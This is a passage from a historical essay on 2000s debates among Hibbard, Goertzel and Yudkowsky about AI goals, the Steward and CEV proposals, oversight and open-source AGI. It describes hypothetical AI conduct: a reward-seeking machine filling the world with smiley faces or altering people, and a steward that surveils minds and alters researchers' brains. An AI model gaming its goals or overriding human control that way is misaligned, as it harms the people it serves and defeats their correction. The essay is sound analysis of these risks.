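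Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent machine would chase an immediate signal. A baby, he argued, first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later develops a rich understanding of her. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard, however, already cared about his wife as well as the sound. He needed to show that a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about her too.

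Understanding might not be enough. Suppose, for example, that the recognition program gives a happy person a score of 0.9 and a smiling mannequin 0.6, and that the resources that keep one person happy could make a million mannequins. A machine that adds up the scores gets 600,000 from the mannequins and 0.9 from the person. The machine may have the information that mannequins feel nothing, but the total doesn't depend on it.

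The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that used an article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. He asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because they made the AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that an AI doesn't read its code and hand it back if the result is wrong: "The AI *is* the code." He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, he wrote, artificial smiles will far outnumber people's frowns.

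This removes the contradiction, because a machine can recognise a mistake in its goals and have no reason to correct it. Hibbard was right that a good recognition program could reject a crude smiley, but Yudkowsky's objection holds if any object scores better than people do, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding one.

By 2004 Hibbard had changed his design so that the machine would keep relearning who was human and what made them happy, based on agreement among the people it currently recognised as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) then asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger version, in which the machine might average people's happiness and would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. Averaging helps in the example above, because a world of mannequins scores 0.6 and a world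 of happy people scores 0.9. An artificial figure that scored 0.99 would recreate the problem, unless people could still correct the program. Hibbard also asked for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must end badly, because Yudkowsky had given him a serious reason to expect failure but had not proved it.

The objection weakens the draft law more than the general case for regulation. The rule would have forced every large project to adopt the same value, so any flaw in that value would have been in all of them. This was close to what Yudkowsky had feared from Congress. But a government could adopt the licences, inspections and chip controls without telling builders what goals to give their machines.

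### Whether the public should have a say

Hibbard also wanted governments involved because he thought anyone who respected people enough to want a safe Singularity for them should ask for their consent. Samantha Atkins, who in 2000 had asked what qualified Yudkowsky to decide for everyone, wrote scornfully on 21 May that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Eight days later, Yudkowsky wrote that democracy has no divine right and "does not confer infallibility". He thought Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew.

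In a note in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, on his web page, Hibbard (2003) compared this to his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He found it ironic that movements claiming to serve humanity had contempt for ordinary humans. Yudkowsky was right that a vote can't make a faulty design safe, but that doesn't answer the argument from consent, which would apply even if the experts were right about the design.

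Hibbard complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky's next proposal also neglected politics before the Singularity. In May 2006, he sent *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* to the organisers of a conference at Stanford. He asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone but a government would enforce its design. Yudkowsky had earlier concluded that unless he used force on rivals, he could only publish his ideas and try to be first.

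## 2004: two proposals for a trustworthy steward

Hibbard wanted elected governments to watch over the most powerful machines. In 2004 Goertzel and Yudkowsky each described a machine that would do the watching itself, and each tried to explain why people who hadn't built it should trust it. Goertzel's Singularity Steward would keep the world roughly as it was until nearly everyone agreed to go further. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what humanity would decide if people knew more and thought better, and act on that.

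### Happiness, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, dated 17 February 2004, Goertzel asked what values should guide the world after a "Transcension", his word for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow. He started with happiness, but added growth because the happiest possible universe might be one endless wave of pleasure, with no thought, life or people. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Humans would still be in danger, "basically begging to be transcended" in his words, because a machine could probably get more happiness and growth by using their matter for something else.

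So he added choice. Under the principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, an AI would try to maximise happiness, growth and choice together, and people could choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

Goertzel acknowledged that the aims of happiness, growth and choice would conflict and that somebody would have to weight them, but he gave no weights. Suppose that leaving a town alone scores 5 for happiness, 1 for growth and 10 for choice, and that replacing its unwilling residents with cleverer beings scores 9, 9 and 0. With equal weights, replacing them wins by 18 to 16. If choice counts double, leaving the town alone wins by 26 to 18. When two beings wanted incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall, which would usually favor a superhuman mind. He said he would never act against his own species, but a legacy of voluntary joyous growth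 mattered more to him than whether humanity lasted for millions of years.

### AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother

Goertzel saw two serious options. "AI Buddha" would follow some version of Voluntary Joyous Growth and rewrite itself until it was vastly superintelligent. "AI Big Brother" would be "an AI dictator with stability as a main goal", keeping the peace and stopping people from creating dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred AI Buddha but thought it riskier. He wanted much more research on primitive AIs before anyone chose.

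He used "Singularity Steward" as a politer name for Big Brother. He expected nanotechnology or genetic engineering to make destroying all life on Earth so easy that someone of moderate intelligence would eventually do it. He didn't think people would give up such technologies, and he doubted that even a human police state could contain them, since rebels would develop countermeasures. He suspected that only an AGI could contain them.

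The Steward would aim to keep the human condition roughly as it was, with improvements such as longer lives and less disease and hunger. It would be only somewhat smarter than people and would depend on them for its survival. It would want to become more intelligent only if it faced an external threat, such as an alien invasion.

Goertzel called building the Steward "a much easier problem" than building an AI that could safely improve itself. He expected only abstract values to survive repeated rewriting, so a self-improving machine would probably lose a goal as concrete as "keep human life much as it is". The Steward wouldn't rewrite itself, so its builders would have to get only one version right.

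The Steward's builders would still have to specify which changes to human life counted as improvements. The Steward would also have to catch every secret AGI project early. If a hidden project produced a self-improving AI, a Steward of fixed intelligence would soon fall behind. It could catch up only by improving itself, which would bring back the problem Goertzel had designed it to avoid.

Goertzel openly described the surveillance this required. The Steward would analyse huge amounts of data to find out who was "plotting against the established order" and whose thinking might lead to dangerous technology. It might work with human scientists on a way to scan brains worldwide in real time, to prevent thoughts of murder or of how to build self-modifying AIs. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of AGI researchers who were determined to start the Singularity according to their own theories.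 He disliked all this but thought it might be the best option if nobody could quickly develop a sound theory of self-improving AI.

He also thought life under a Steward could be very good. With cheap food and power, people might live in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, and devote themselves to mathematics, music and art. He contrasted this with Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, where robots place unlimited value on human happiness and none on human will. A Steward could value free will at least as much as happiness, and interfere only when people seemed likely to endanger the whole species.

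The Steward and selected scientists would study the more dangerous technologies very slowly. Its hard-wired code would forbid any move towards a Transcension unless both the Steward and "the vast majority of human beings" agreed. This gave people a veto that they lacked in Yudkowsky's earlier scheme, in which he expected the Sysop to free itself from human interference. But they had no vote on what the Steward did in the meantime. Their consent would also be hard to interpret, because a machine that suppresses thoughts about building AI could influence what people think about a Transcension. A researcher whose brain it had altered would presumably still count towards the majority.

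### Persuading everyone else

Goertzel's main worry was that a power bloc would build the Steward to serve its own interests, which he thought was the most likely outcome. He saw two routes to a better one. People might reform the world's culture and politics until they were more rational and ethical, or a fairly small group with good intentions might build the Steward and put it to work. This group could be an international team of scientists, or people within the United Nations or a national government.

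He hoped that a "Global Brain" would connect these routes. This AGI would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and feed them back, and it might create the good institutions that people had failed to create on their own. But he wrote that building it would take a group with a lot of money and "genuinely broad-minded positive ethical intentions", so a trustworthy group would still have to exist first.

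The more ambitious option, an AI Buddha, raised a different problem of consent. Goertzel reasoned that a Transcension was more likely to succeed if more people accepted it, and that more would accept it if they could go on living on Earth as before. He doubted that anyone could guarantee this. The builders could promise it falsely, try to convince people that the rewards were worth the risk, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion because it respected choice, and he was hopeful because people had eventually embraced nearly every earlier technology. He didn't say what the builders should do if people still refused after hearing the arguments.

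His plan was to study AIs below the human level quickly, publish the findings and educate the public. If self-modifying AGI then looked "too scary", the next step was to build a Steward. If the danger looked acceptable compared with other dangers, it was to build AGIs as fast as possible. He left open who would make this judgement. He hoped that a broad group of people would choose the AI's ethical principle, but he wasn't sure that American-style democracy, which Hibbard preferred, was the best way to do it, and he left the question of procedure for another essay. He also opposed leaving the choice to one person or a "tiny research team", which is hard to reconcile with his hope that a small group might build the Steward.

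Goertzel later returned to the idea of the Steward, calling it a "Global AI Nanny." The *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* includes his article on whether humanity should build one to delay the Singularity.

### What humanity would decide

Yudkowsky announced his own proposal in June. In *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would "assume the entire human species is okay with this". The proposal was an essay titled *Collective Volition*, which the Institute later reissued as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It describes what a Friendly AI should do but not how to build one, which he considered much harder.

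Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky said his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew what was inside. Someone who gave Fred box A would be doing what he asked but not helping him get the diamond.

Fred also decides to kill Steve, and says it's because Steve hurts people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might find that he hates Steve and has invented the reason. It might also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and wants to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include the murder.

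The AI would do something similar for all of humanity, starting from models of individual minds. It would estimate what people would decide if they knew more and thought faster and better. It would consider how they wanted to change themselves, so Fred's wish to stop hating would count for more than his hatred. It would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured together. Finally, it would look for decisions that these improved versions of people agreed on.

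A village of 100 people deciding whether to drain a marsh shows how this could differ from a vote. Sixty want to drain it because they think it causes a fever, ten fish there and strongly object, and thirty don't care. The villagers would vote to drain it. But if the fever actually comes from the well, and fifty of the sixty would lose interest if they knew, the AI would compare ten mild supporters with ten determined opponents and leave the marsh alone.

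Yudkowsky wanted the AI to track how uncertain its predictions were, how much people contradicted themselves, and how hard it would be to explain the result to them as they are now. The greater each of these was, the less the AI should do. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there was an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already existed. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

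He expected some agreement because hatreds tend to cancel out, while good wishes for everyone add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, he wrote, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted good things for everyone. This hope depends on most people wanting to be better, which he admitted he believed on intuition. If they don't, the AI might find nothing that humanity wants, and he said it must then report failure rather than force an answer.

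Within two days of writing the essay, he had changed his mind and now thought its rules on how much agreement the AI needed might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. He wanted collective volition mainly as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would work out what code humanity would want to run and could then replace itself. The result might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

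A few readers thought the AI would be a servant that found out what people wanted and supplied it. In an SL4 post on 12 June, also headed *Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that he hadn't designed it that way because an AI with the fixed aim of satisfying people's wants might alter people so that they were easy to satisfy. He proposed instead that the AI treat its decisions as an approximation of what the improved version of humanity would decide. If those people would refuse to let anyone alter them in this way, an AI that approximated their decisions accurately would refuse too. This avoids the flaw he had found in Hibbard's happiness-seeking machine only if the approximation is accurate, and he had no method for producing an accurate one.

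### Programmers without a larger vote

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to leave the decision to whoever understood the AI best. He called the programmers of a Friendly AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

Yudkowsky tested this by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build a superintelligence, and that they were skilled enough to succeed and sincerely afraid of making a moral mistake. They would ignore advice to adopt American values, just as he would ignore their advice to follow the Qur'an. The only advice either side could expect the other to take was to distrust its present opinions, work out what it would think if it were wiser, and include everybody else in the calculation. He concluded that he should follow this advice himself. If other builders did too, they would have less reason to fight over who built the first AI.

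For the same reason, he refused to write a bill of rights into the AI. He wrote that if he drew up ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted that this could turn out very badly, since if 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Samantha Atkins suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than humanity as a whole. He replied that somebody would need a standard for choosing that individual, and that programmers who supplied their own standard would be "taking over the world by proxy".

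Yudkowsky's programmers would still choose how to model people, what order to improve them in and whose minds to include at the start. He conceded this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His scheme would stop a programmer from writing in a favourite religion or party, but a less visible choice about method might matter just as much.

### The last human check

Before the AI acted irrevocably, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also vote to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He wasn't sure whether a judge would be necessary, and left the question to his unfinished theory of Friendly AI.

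He forbade the programmers to edit the outcome because editing it would let them rule through the AI. Repeated refusals could have a similar effect, since someone who rejects enough outcomes will eventually get one they like. He therefore allowed "at least three tries" and treated more than three as a sign of incompetence. Choosing among three outcomes would give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and choosing among sixteen would give them four. After the final decision, they would have no special role.

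The judge would have an extremely hard job. Yudkowsky noted that an American of 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 horrifying, including interracial marriage, which even most abolitionists rejected. A good future would probably shock the judge as well, so disgust would be poor evidence that the AI had failed. But a judge who had learned to discount disgust might approve a real disaster. The judge could also only accept or reject the whole outcome, even if it seemed excellent except for one terrible feature.

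Goertzel rejected this check in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel, 2005), which he posted to SL4 on 31 August. He imagined that very intelligent minds tend to settle into one of a few outlooks, and that which one a person reaches depends partly on their surroundings. If, say, 40% of the predicted paths led to one outlook, 35% to another and 25% to a third, he saw no good reason to let the most common one shape the universe. A judge who tried to divide the universe among the three groups might impose an arrangement that none of them wanted.

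Goertzel suggested repeating the process. Humanity would study the first machine's prediction, a second machine would predict the wishes of the people who had studied it, and so on until successive predictions largely agreed. He liked this because living people would take part in deciding their own fate. But it might not make the predictions more accurate, since they could converge just because people had come to believe them. He thought an accurate predictor would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI, and said he offered the idea mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement".

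Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or even showed its reasoning, because they would start asking it for answers and stop working out their own philosophies. People living under it could disagree with what it did, but they could not check its reasoning for mistakes.

### Shared errors and rival builders

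In his February essay, Goertzel had already objected to the idea behind collective volition. Yudkowsky was by then using "humane" to mean what humans wish they were, rather than what they are. Goertzel doubted that this had a single meaning, because the result might depend on the algorithm used to combine people's wishes. He also thought most people could be seriously wrong. At many times in history, most people had believed slavery was ethical, and most people now valued belief in God, which he considered ethically undesirable and didn't want to pass on to an AGI. He admitted that it might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal" to judge most of humanity wrong. He argued that asking what wiser people would want didn't solve the problem, because somebody would first have to define wisdom.

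Extrapolation answers part of this. If people believe something only because they have their facts wrong, the AI can predict what they would think with better information. Yudkowsky also proposed approaching wisdom gradually. The AI would work out how people would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then how those wiser people would define it, and so on. He accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different stable answers, as long as each answer produced a good place to live. Goertzel's point about the algorithm therefore still holds. Goertzel would instead have started from Voluntary Joyous Growth, which he admitted suited modern American culture better than most others, so he too would have chosen for everyone.

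Hibbard's objections in December 2005 were mostly about what would happen before the AI was finished. He found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Defense Department or the Japanese government. Even if it got ahead, he expected the American government to seize the work and threaten to imprison staff who continued or publicised it. He gave the example of George Davida, an engineering professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

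He also asked what would stop other builders if the extrapolation failed and the Institute's AI shut itself down. Yudkowsky had written that until the final launch, the programmers could always say no and leave humanity no worse off, but in the same essay he warned of a "plentiful supply of dabblers" who might kill everyone by accident. If a rival were close to finishing, refusing would leave the future to that rival. A Last Judge who knew this would be under great pressure to approve a doubtful result. Goertzel's Steward was at least meant to stop rivals, though it would have to exist before they succeeded.

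Hibbard wanted a superintelligence to keep responding to people, and criticised Yudkowsky for proposing to compute a "final" volition in advance. The criticism was partly unfair, since Yudkowsky expected the first procedure to replace itself and hoped people would vote directly once they were wise enough. But until then the AI would follow its predictions of what people wished, even when people protested.

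### Choosing the stewards and removing them

In practice, the Institute itself would choose the people in charge. In its bulletin of 18 May, *The SIAI Voice*, the new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), reported that the team to build a Friendly AI had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and that the Institute was recruiting the rest. It was trying to raise $10,000 in matching funds to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. Its policy was not to start any project that might threaten humanity's survival until the net result was proven to be good for everyone, but Emerson named no outsider who would check the proof.

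The public had even less influence. Yudkowsky worried that speculation about what collective volition would produce was a distraction, so he announced that SL4 members would have to donate to the Institute before they could argue about it. The price was $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month or $1,000 until the Singularity, though anyone could still point out a problem for free.

Before a launch, donors could stop giving and programmers could resign, but neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel proposed a separate body to appoint and dismiss the people in charge. Anthropic later created such a body, a trust that elects some of its directors. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would be independent only if the programmers picked someone willing to disappoint them. He later wrote in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that this target was only for builders who were "extremely confident" that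 they could give an advanced AGI complicated goals. The builders themselves would presumably judge whether they had reached that point.

Removing the machine would be harder still. People could in theory shut down Goertzel's Steward, because it would depend on them to survive, but they would have to organise in secret while it watched for plots against the established order. Yudkowsky's AI would replace itself or shut down if it predicted that a wiser humanity would want that. If it predicted wrongly, living people could not vote to overrule it.

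## 2007 to 2012: whether AGI code should be public

The machines Goertzel and Yudkowsky described in 2004 would both have depended on a small group of builders whom outsiders could not check. Publishing the code would at least let outsiders inspect it. In January 2000 Yudkowsky planned to do this, but he had dropped the idea by September. Goertzel revived it in 2007, and this time the Singularity Institute paid for some of the work.

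### From Novamente to OpenCog

Goertzel had wanted outside help for years. Four weeks after Webmind closed, he wrote in *How to help create a singularity* (2001) that he hoped to release an improved version of its engine by the end of the year, for others to extend as they wished. But Novamente kept its code private, and in October 2007 he still hadn't decided how much to reveal. He said in an interview, *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), that he had a 350-page manuscript describing the design and kept debating "whether to publish it or keep it secret". At that point, he and the Institute had only "been considering" OpenCog, a project that would include versions of some of Novamente's core algorithms along with other people's work.

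Novamente relied mainly on three algorithms, one for logical reasoning with probabilities, one for evolving small programs to fit a specification, and one for selecting which knowledge to focus on. Goertzel said that any of them alone would need impossible amounts of computing power as problems grew harder, and that his design avoided this by letting them pass parts of a problem to each other. If he was right, a rival would gain much less from the separate algorithms than from the manuscript that explained how to combine them.

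Goertzel ended up publishing a version of the design too. *The Open Cognition Project*, OpenCog's home page as of March 2009, lists the logic and program-evolving components and links to an online book on the design of a complete AGI. According to blog posts collected by Open Hub, Goertzel converted much of the documentation from Novamente's, while the programmers removed "crufty and embarrassing bits" from the code.

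According to the home page, the Institute began paying for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt, in January 2008. David Hart, who was organising the release, proposed in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS* (2008) to have the code in a public repository by 23 May, the last Friday before Google's summer students started. That October, 30 people came to a developers' meeting in California.

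Some parts of OpenCog took longer to release. In March 2009 a developer, Nil (2009), reported in *MOSES integrated* that he had added the program-evolving component but that many of its files had no licence. Goertzel told him to insert one, and Pitt asked whether the project had the right to change the existing terms. An outside programmer who downloaded OpenCog that November couldn't compile it, and found comments saying that pieces were missing because Novamente hadn't released them. When he complained online about eighteen months later, one of OpenCog's leaders replied that the team had released all the major features as it cleaned them up in 2008 and 2009, and that some others, written in a hurry for Novamente's customers, were easier to rewrite than to publish. The two accounts are compatible if the programmer caught the project halfway through, but he had also come away thinking that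 he could contribute only by joining its inner circle.

### Who would own the contributions

OpenCog's founders wanted volunteers to improve the code and companies, including Novamente, to sell products based on it. In a paper at AGI-08, the first AGI conference, Hart and Goertzel promised to release OpenCog under version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Anyone who distributes a changed version of a program under this licence must give the recipients its source code. By April, Hart (2008) favoured the stricter Affero licence, which also gives people who use a changed version over a network the right to its source code. He wanted an exception so that add-on modules could carry other licences.

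He also proposed that contributors keep the copyright in their work but grant the Institute one too. If a volunteer made the logic engine faster, Novamente couldn't use the faster engine in a virtual pet and keep the source secret under the Affero licence alone. Under Hart's plan, the Institute could sell or give Novamente a separate licence that allowed this. It could also change the whole project's licence later. The volunteer could reuse the improvement anywhere, but Hart didn't propose giving contributors a vote on such deals or a share of the income.

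In May, Hart gave instructions that the copyright notices should name the Institute as the owner of work it had funded and Novamente as the owner of everything else. Volunteers who disliked this could fork the code, as in Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, but they wouldn't have the right to license closed versions.

None of these terms restricted what anyone did with the program in private. A group could copy OpenCog, remove a safety feature and run the result on its own machines without breaking the licence, as long as it did not distribute the result or offer it to users. The licence governed the sharing of improvements, so safety would require other measures.

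### Why the Institute supported it

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die if Novamente succeeded. Two years later Novamente's founder, Goertzel, became the Institute's Director of Research, and was still signing emails with that title in March 2009. Goertzel explained the arrangement to Nason as a division of labour. He said his company's team cared about ethics but was "first and foremost concerned with making the AGI". The Institute, he said, could think about the wider consequences, and it existed to explore questions such as how to develop open-source AGI responsibly.

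Institute insiders gave more practical reasons in later online discussions. They said critics had complained that the Institute wrote no code and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it sponsored OpenCog and appointed a professor, but its reputation hardly changed. They also said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and that funding his project had been executive director Tyler Emerson's idea. One was willing to call it a mistake by Emerson.

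They wrote this after the two sides had drifted apart, and may have played down the Institute's earlier enthusiasm. But the explanation fits Yudkowsky's 2010 remark that Goertzel was harmless because he wouldn't succeed. If the chance of success was negligible, the Institute could gain some credibility at little risk. Still, it was paying programmers to make success more likely, on a project whose stated long-term goal was the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI".

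In October 2010, Goertzel described himself in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* as only an advisor to the Institute. OpenCog was getting its money elsewhere. That month, Goertzel reported in *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that he had almost secured two years' pay for a handful of full-time workers. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China were also using the software to control robots, and Novamente's consulting work paid for small improvements.

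### Whether more readers would find more faults

The same conference included *Open Source AI*, a paper by Hibbard, who had argued for regulation in 2003. The paper started from a dispute between Legg and Yudkowsky about whether anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly. Legg had argued in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this distinction made no difference, because a machine has to carry out its intentions, and even store them, in the physical world. He concluded that if proof was impossible, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design.

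Hibbard's objection to Yudkowsky is too strong. A proof that assumed working hardware could still rule out many ways for a program to go wrong, even if it guaranteed less than Yudkowsky might like. But Hibbard's case for publication doesn't depend on this objection. He pointed out that proofs often contain errors, which other mathematicians find after publication, and that outsiders could also check whether the program met the conditions the proof assumed.

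Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, made a similar argument from experience with software. They cited "Linus's law", which holds that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone. They thought a closed team would struggle to get criticism of the same quality. If a team published its theory of safety but kept its code private, outsiders could not tell whether the code followed the theory.

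Linus's law depends on how many people read and understand the code, which may be far fewer than the number allowed to. Even interested programmers had trouble getting OpenCog to run. A closed project could also hire outside reviewers and swear them to secrecy, but it couldn't easily convince the public that it had chosen reviewers who were willing to embarrass it.

Finding a fault also doesn't remove it from every copy. If a reader discovers that the AI can accidentally rewrite its own goals, OpenCog's maintainers can correct their version, but they can't correct a copy somebody made the month before. Someone who ignores a correction to an ordinary program mostly endangers their own computer, but with a self-improving AI they might endanger everyone. Developers of open-weight models later had the same difficulty recalling what they had published.

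### Designers as everybody's agents

Hibbard also made a political argument for publishing AI designs. A complex society relies on experts who act for other people, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. These agents may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they do. Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI, and the managers who paid for it, would represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because their decisions would affect everyone so deeply. They would also face an intense temptation to cheat. The law didn't yet recognise them as humanity's agents, and he wanted it to do so and to require them to publish the design.

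Hibbard was thinking of a future in which machines did every job better than people and the machines' owners took the profits. People would also be able to buy extensions for their brains, so the rich would become cleverer than the poor. The poor might then no longer understand the language in which the cleverest people and machines discussed politics. He noted that writers usually described the threat as machines against humanity, but he thought it was also important to stop a small group from using AI to rule everyone else.

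Hibbard's own earlier work suggests that publishing the code would do only a little to prevent this. In 2003 he had expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion machines. A citizen with a laptop could read the code but not run it, and couldn't tell what the owner was using the AI for or whether the owner was running the published version. Hibbard's general principle, that agents should reveal their decisions and circumstances, addresses this problem better than publishing the code does, because it would require records of how the owners used the machine as well as a copy of its design.

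He also hoped that openness would improve the politics. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, as open source. He wrote that none of his fears about the release came true and that the users' generosity kept surprising him, while people using a proprietary system in his department mistrusted each other. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It's also a poor guide to AGI, because nobody could gain much power by taking Vis5D away from everyone else.

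Goertzel and Pitt shared his distrust of elites. They were sceptical of any self-appointed group that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They argued that secrecy wouldn't make such a group reliable, because someone might subvert its leaders or seize the work by force, and a member might defect after a quarrel or for money. A public project leaves much less to steal. But all these dangers involve the wrong people getting hold of an AGI, and publishing it would make it available to many of them at once.

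### Eurisko's missing source

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. It reportedly helped win a championship in a war game and designed good integrated circuits. Lenat never released the source code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, proposed writing an open-source version. It argued that nobody had ever reproduced Eurisko's results, so they might be an illusion, like the apparent arithmetic of Clever Hans, a horse that was reading his questioner's body language.

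Yudkowsky replied, "I'm glad the source code isn't published", and added that rewriting the program, Eurisko, would be no service to humanity. In 2002 he had guessed that closed source was one reason other researchers never built on Eurisko, and he was now pleased that they hadn't.

Eurisko changed itself by throwing together whatever worked. He didn't claim that it was about to take over the world, but he expected that if programmers kept making such programs a little more impressive, one would eventually improve itself out of control. He didn't know how many steps that would take. He thought a Friendly AI would instead have to change itself precisely, guided by a theory of intelligence stronger than existing theories of probability and decision-making. He was willing to publish ideas about precise self-modification, and said he had already written up some of them, but he objected to publishing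 working code that would bring AGI closer without making it any safer.

Other readers thought the danger was remote. One cited a recent paper from leading researchers whose program controlled a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares wide, and doubted that the monkey would break out. Someone replied that ape and human brains are very similar, so a small improvement can have enormous effects. Another reader worried that if the best programmers became afraid to build anything ambitious, humanity might never get the tools it needed to solve its other problems.

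Another objection was that Yudkowsky was relying on "security by obscurity", which means hoping that attackers won't find out how a system works. Security engineers distrust this because a determined attacker may find out while the defenders remain ignorant. On this view, well-intentioned researchers should know at least as much as anyone else, so that they can build their own AGI in response to a dangerous one, though this would work only if theirs was ready in time. Obscurity did seem to be effective for Lenat's program. After half an hour with his most detailed papers, the poster still couldn't work out the main loop, and concluded that rebuilding the program would take a lot of original work.

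Openness could reduce the number of faults and still increase the danger. If each attempt at a more capable self-modifying program has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, one secret team that makes ten attempts runs a total risk of about 10%. If publication attracts nine more teams, each making ten attempts, the total rises to 63%. If public criticism halves the risk of every attempt, the total is still 39%, and criticism would have to cut the risk of each attempt about tenfold to bring the total back to 10%. These figures are invented, and openness would look better if the other teams would have gone ahead anyway or if they all share code that one good critic could fix.

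Hibbard acknowledged that malicious or incompetent people might use open code to build harmful AIs. He proposed that competent people build AIs first and use them to stop the harmful ones. As in 2003, he counted on slow progress and on the greater resources of democratic governments. But if a democracy published its design, a rival could skip years of research and need only the hardware.

He had a better answer to people who compared AI with nuclear weapons, whose makers keep the details secret. Nuclear weapons only kill and destroy, so the elites who control them lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. An elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and more powerful, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. Secrecy is therefore less safe for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this doesn't make publication safe, because the features that make an AGI worth sharing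 also give people reasons to misuse it.

Goertzel and Pitt accepted that terrorists might fork an open project and create something terribly destructive. They took some comfort in the fact that terrorist groups rarely used the dangerous technical knowledge that was already public, apparently because their members seldom had the skills to turn it into working machines. They didn't know how far this protection extended. A finished AGI might also weaken it, since copying working software takes less skill than building a weapon from a textbook. They preferred openness on balance but called this an intuition, and wrote that nobody could weigh the two sides rigorously. Goertzel (2016) later conceded that any particular AGI system might be safer if left with a chosen group of well-meaning people.

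Yudkowsky moved further towards secrecy. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he imagined a "Manhattan Project on an island somewhere", where well-paid researchers could work together without publishing anything that brought disaster closer. He saw almost no hope of this happening.

### Steering a project that anyone can copy

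Goertzel and Pitt didn't think anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They expected little help from governments. They argued that a country that banned the research before a dramatic success, or "AGI Sputnik moment", would lose useful products and let its rivals get ahead. After such a success, the benefits would be so obvious that at least one country would refuse to give them up. Officials would also have to distinguish AGI research from narrow AI, and a dozen experts at a recent workshop had failed to agree on tests for progress towards AGI. This difficulty is a good argument against banning AGI by name, but a weaker one against Hibbard's 2003 draft law, which limited computing speed and didn't need to define general intelligence.

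Several of their proposals concerned who would influence the AI as it developed. They wanted its early self-improvement to be slow and to involve people at every stage, which they noted was almost the opposite of confining an AI in a sealed environment. The AI would need a strong built-in wish to consult others before changing itself. It should also exist alongside other AGIs with similar values, which could correct it if it went wrong. They admitted that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

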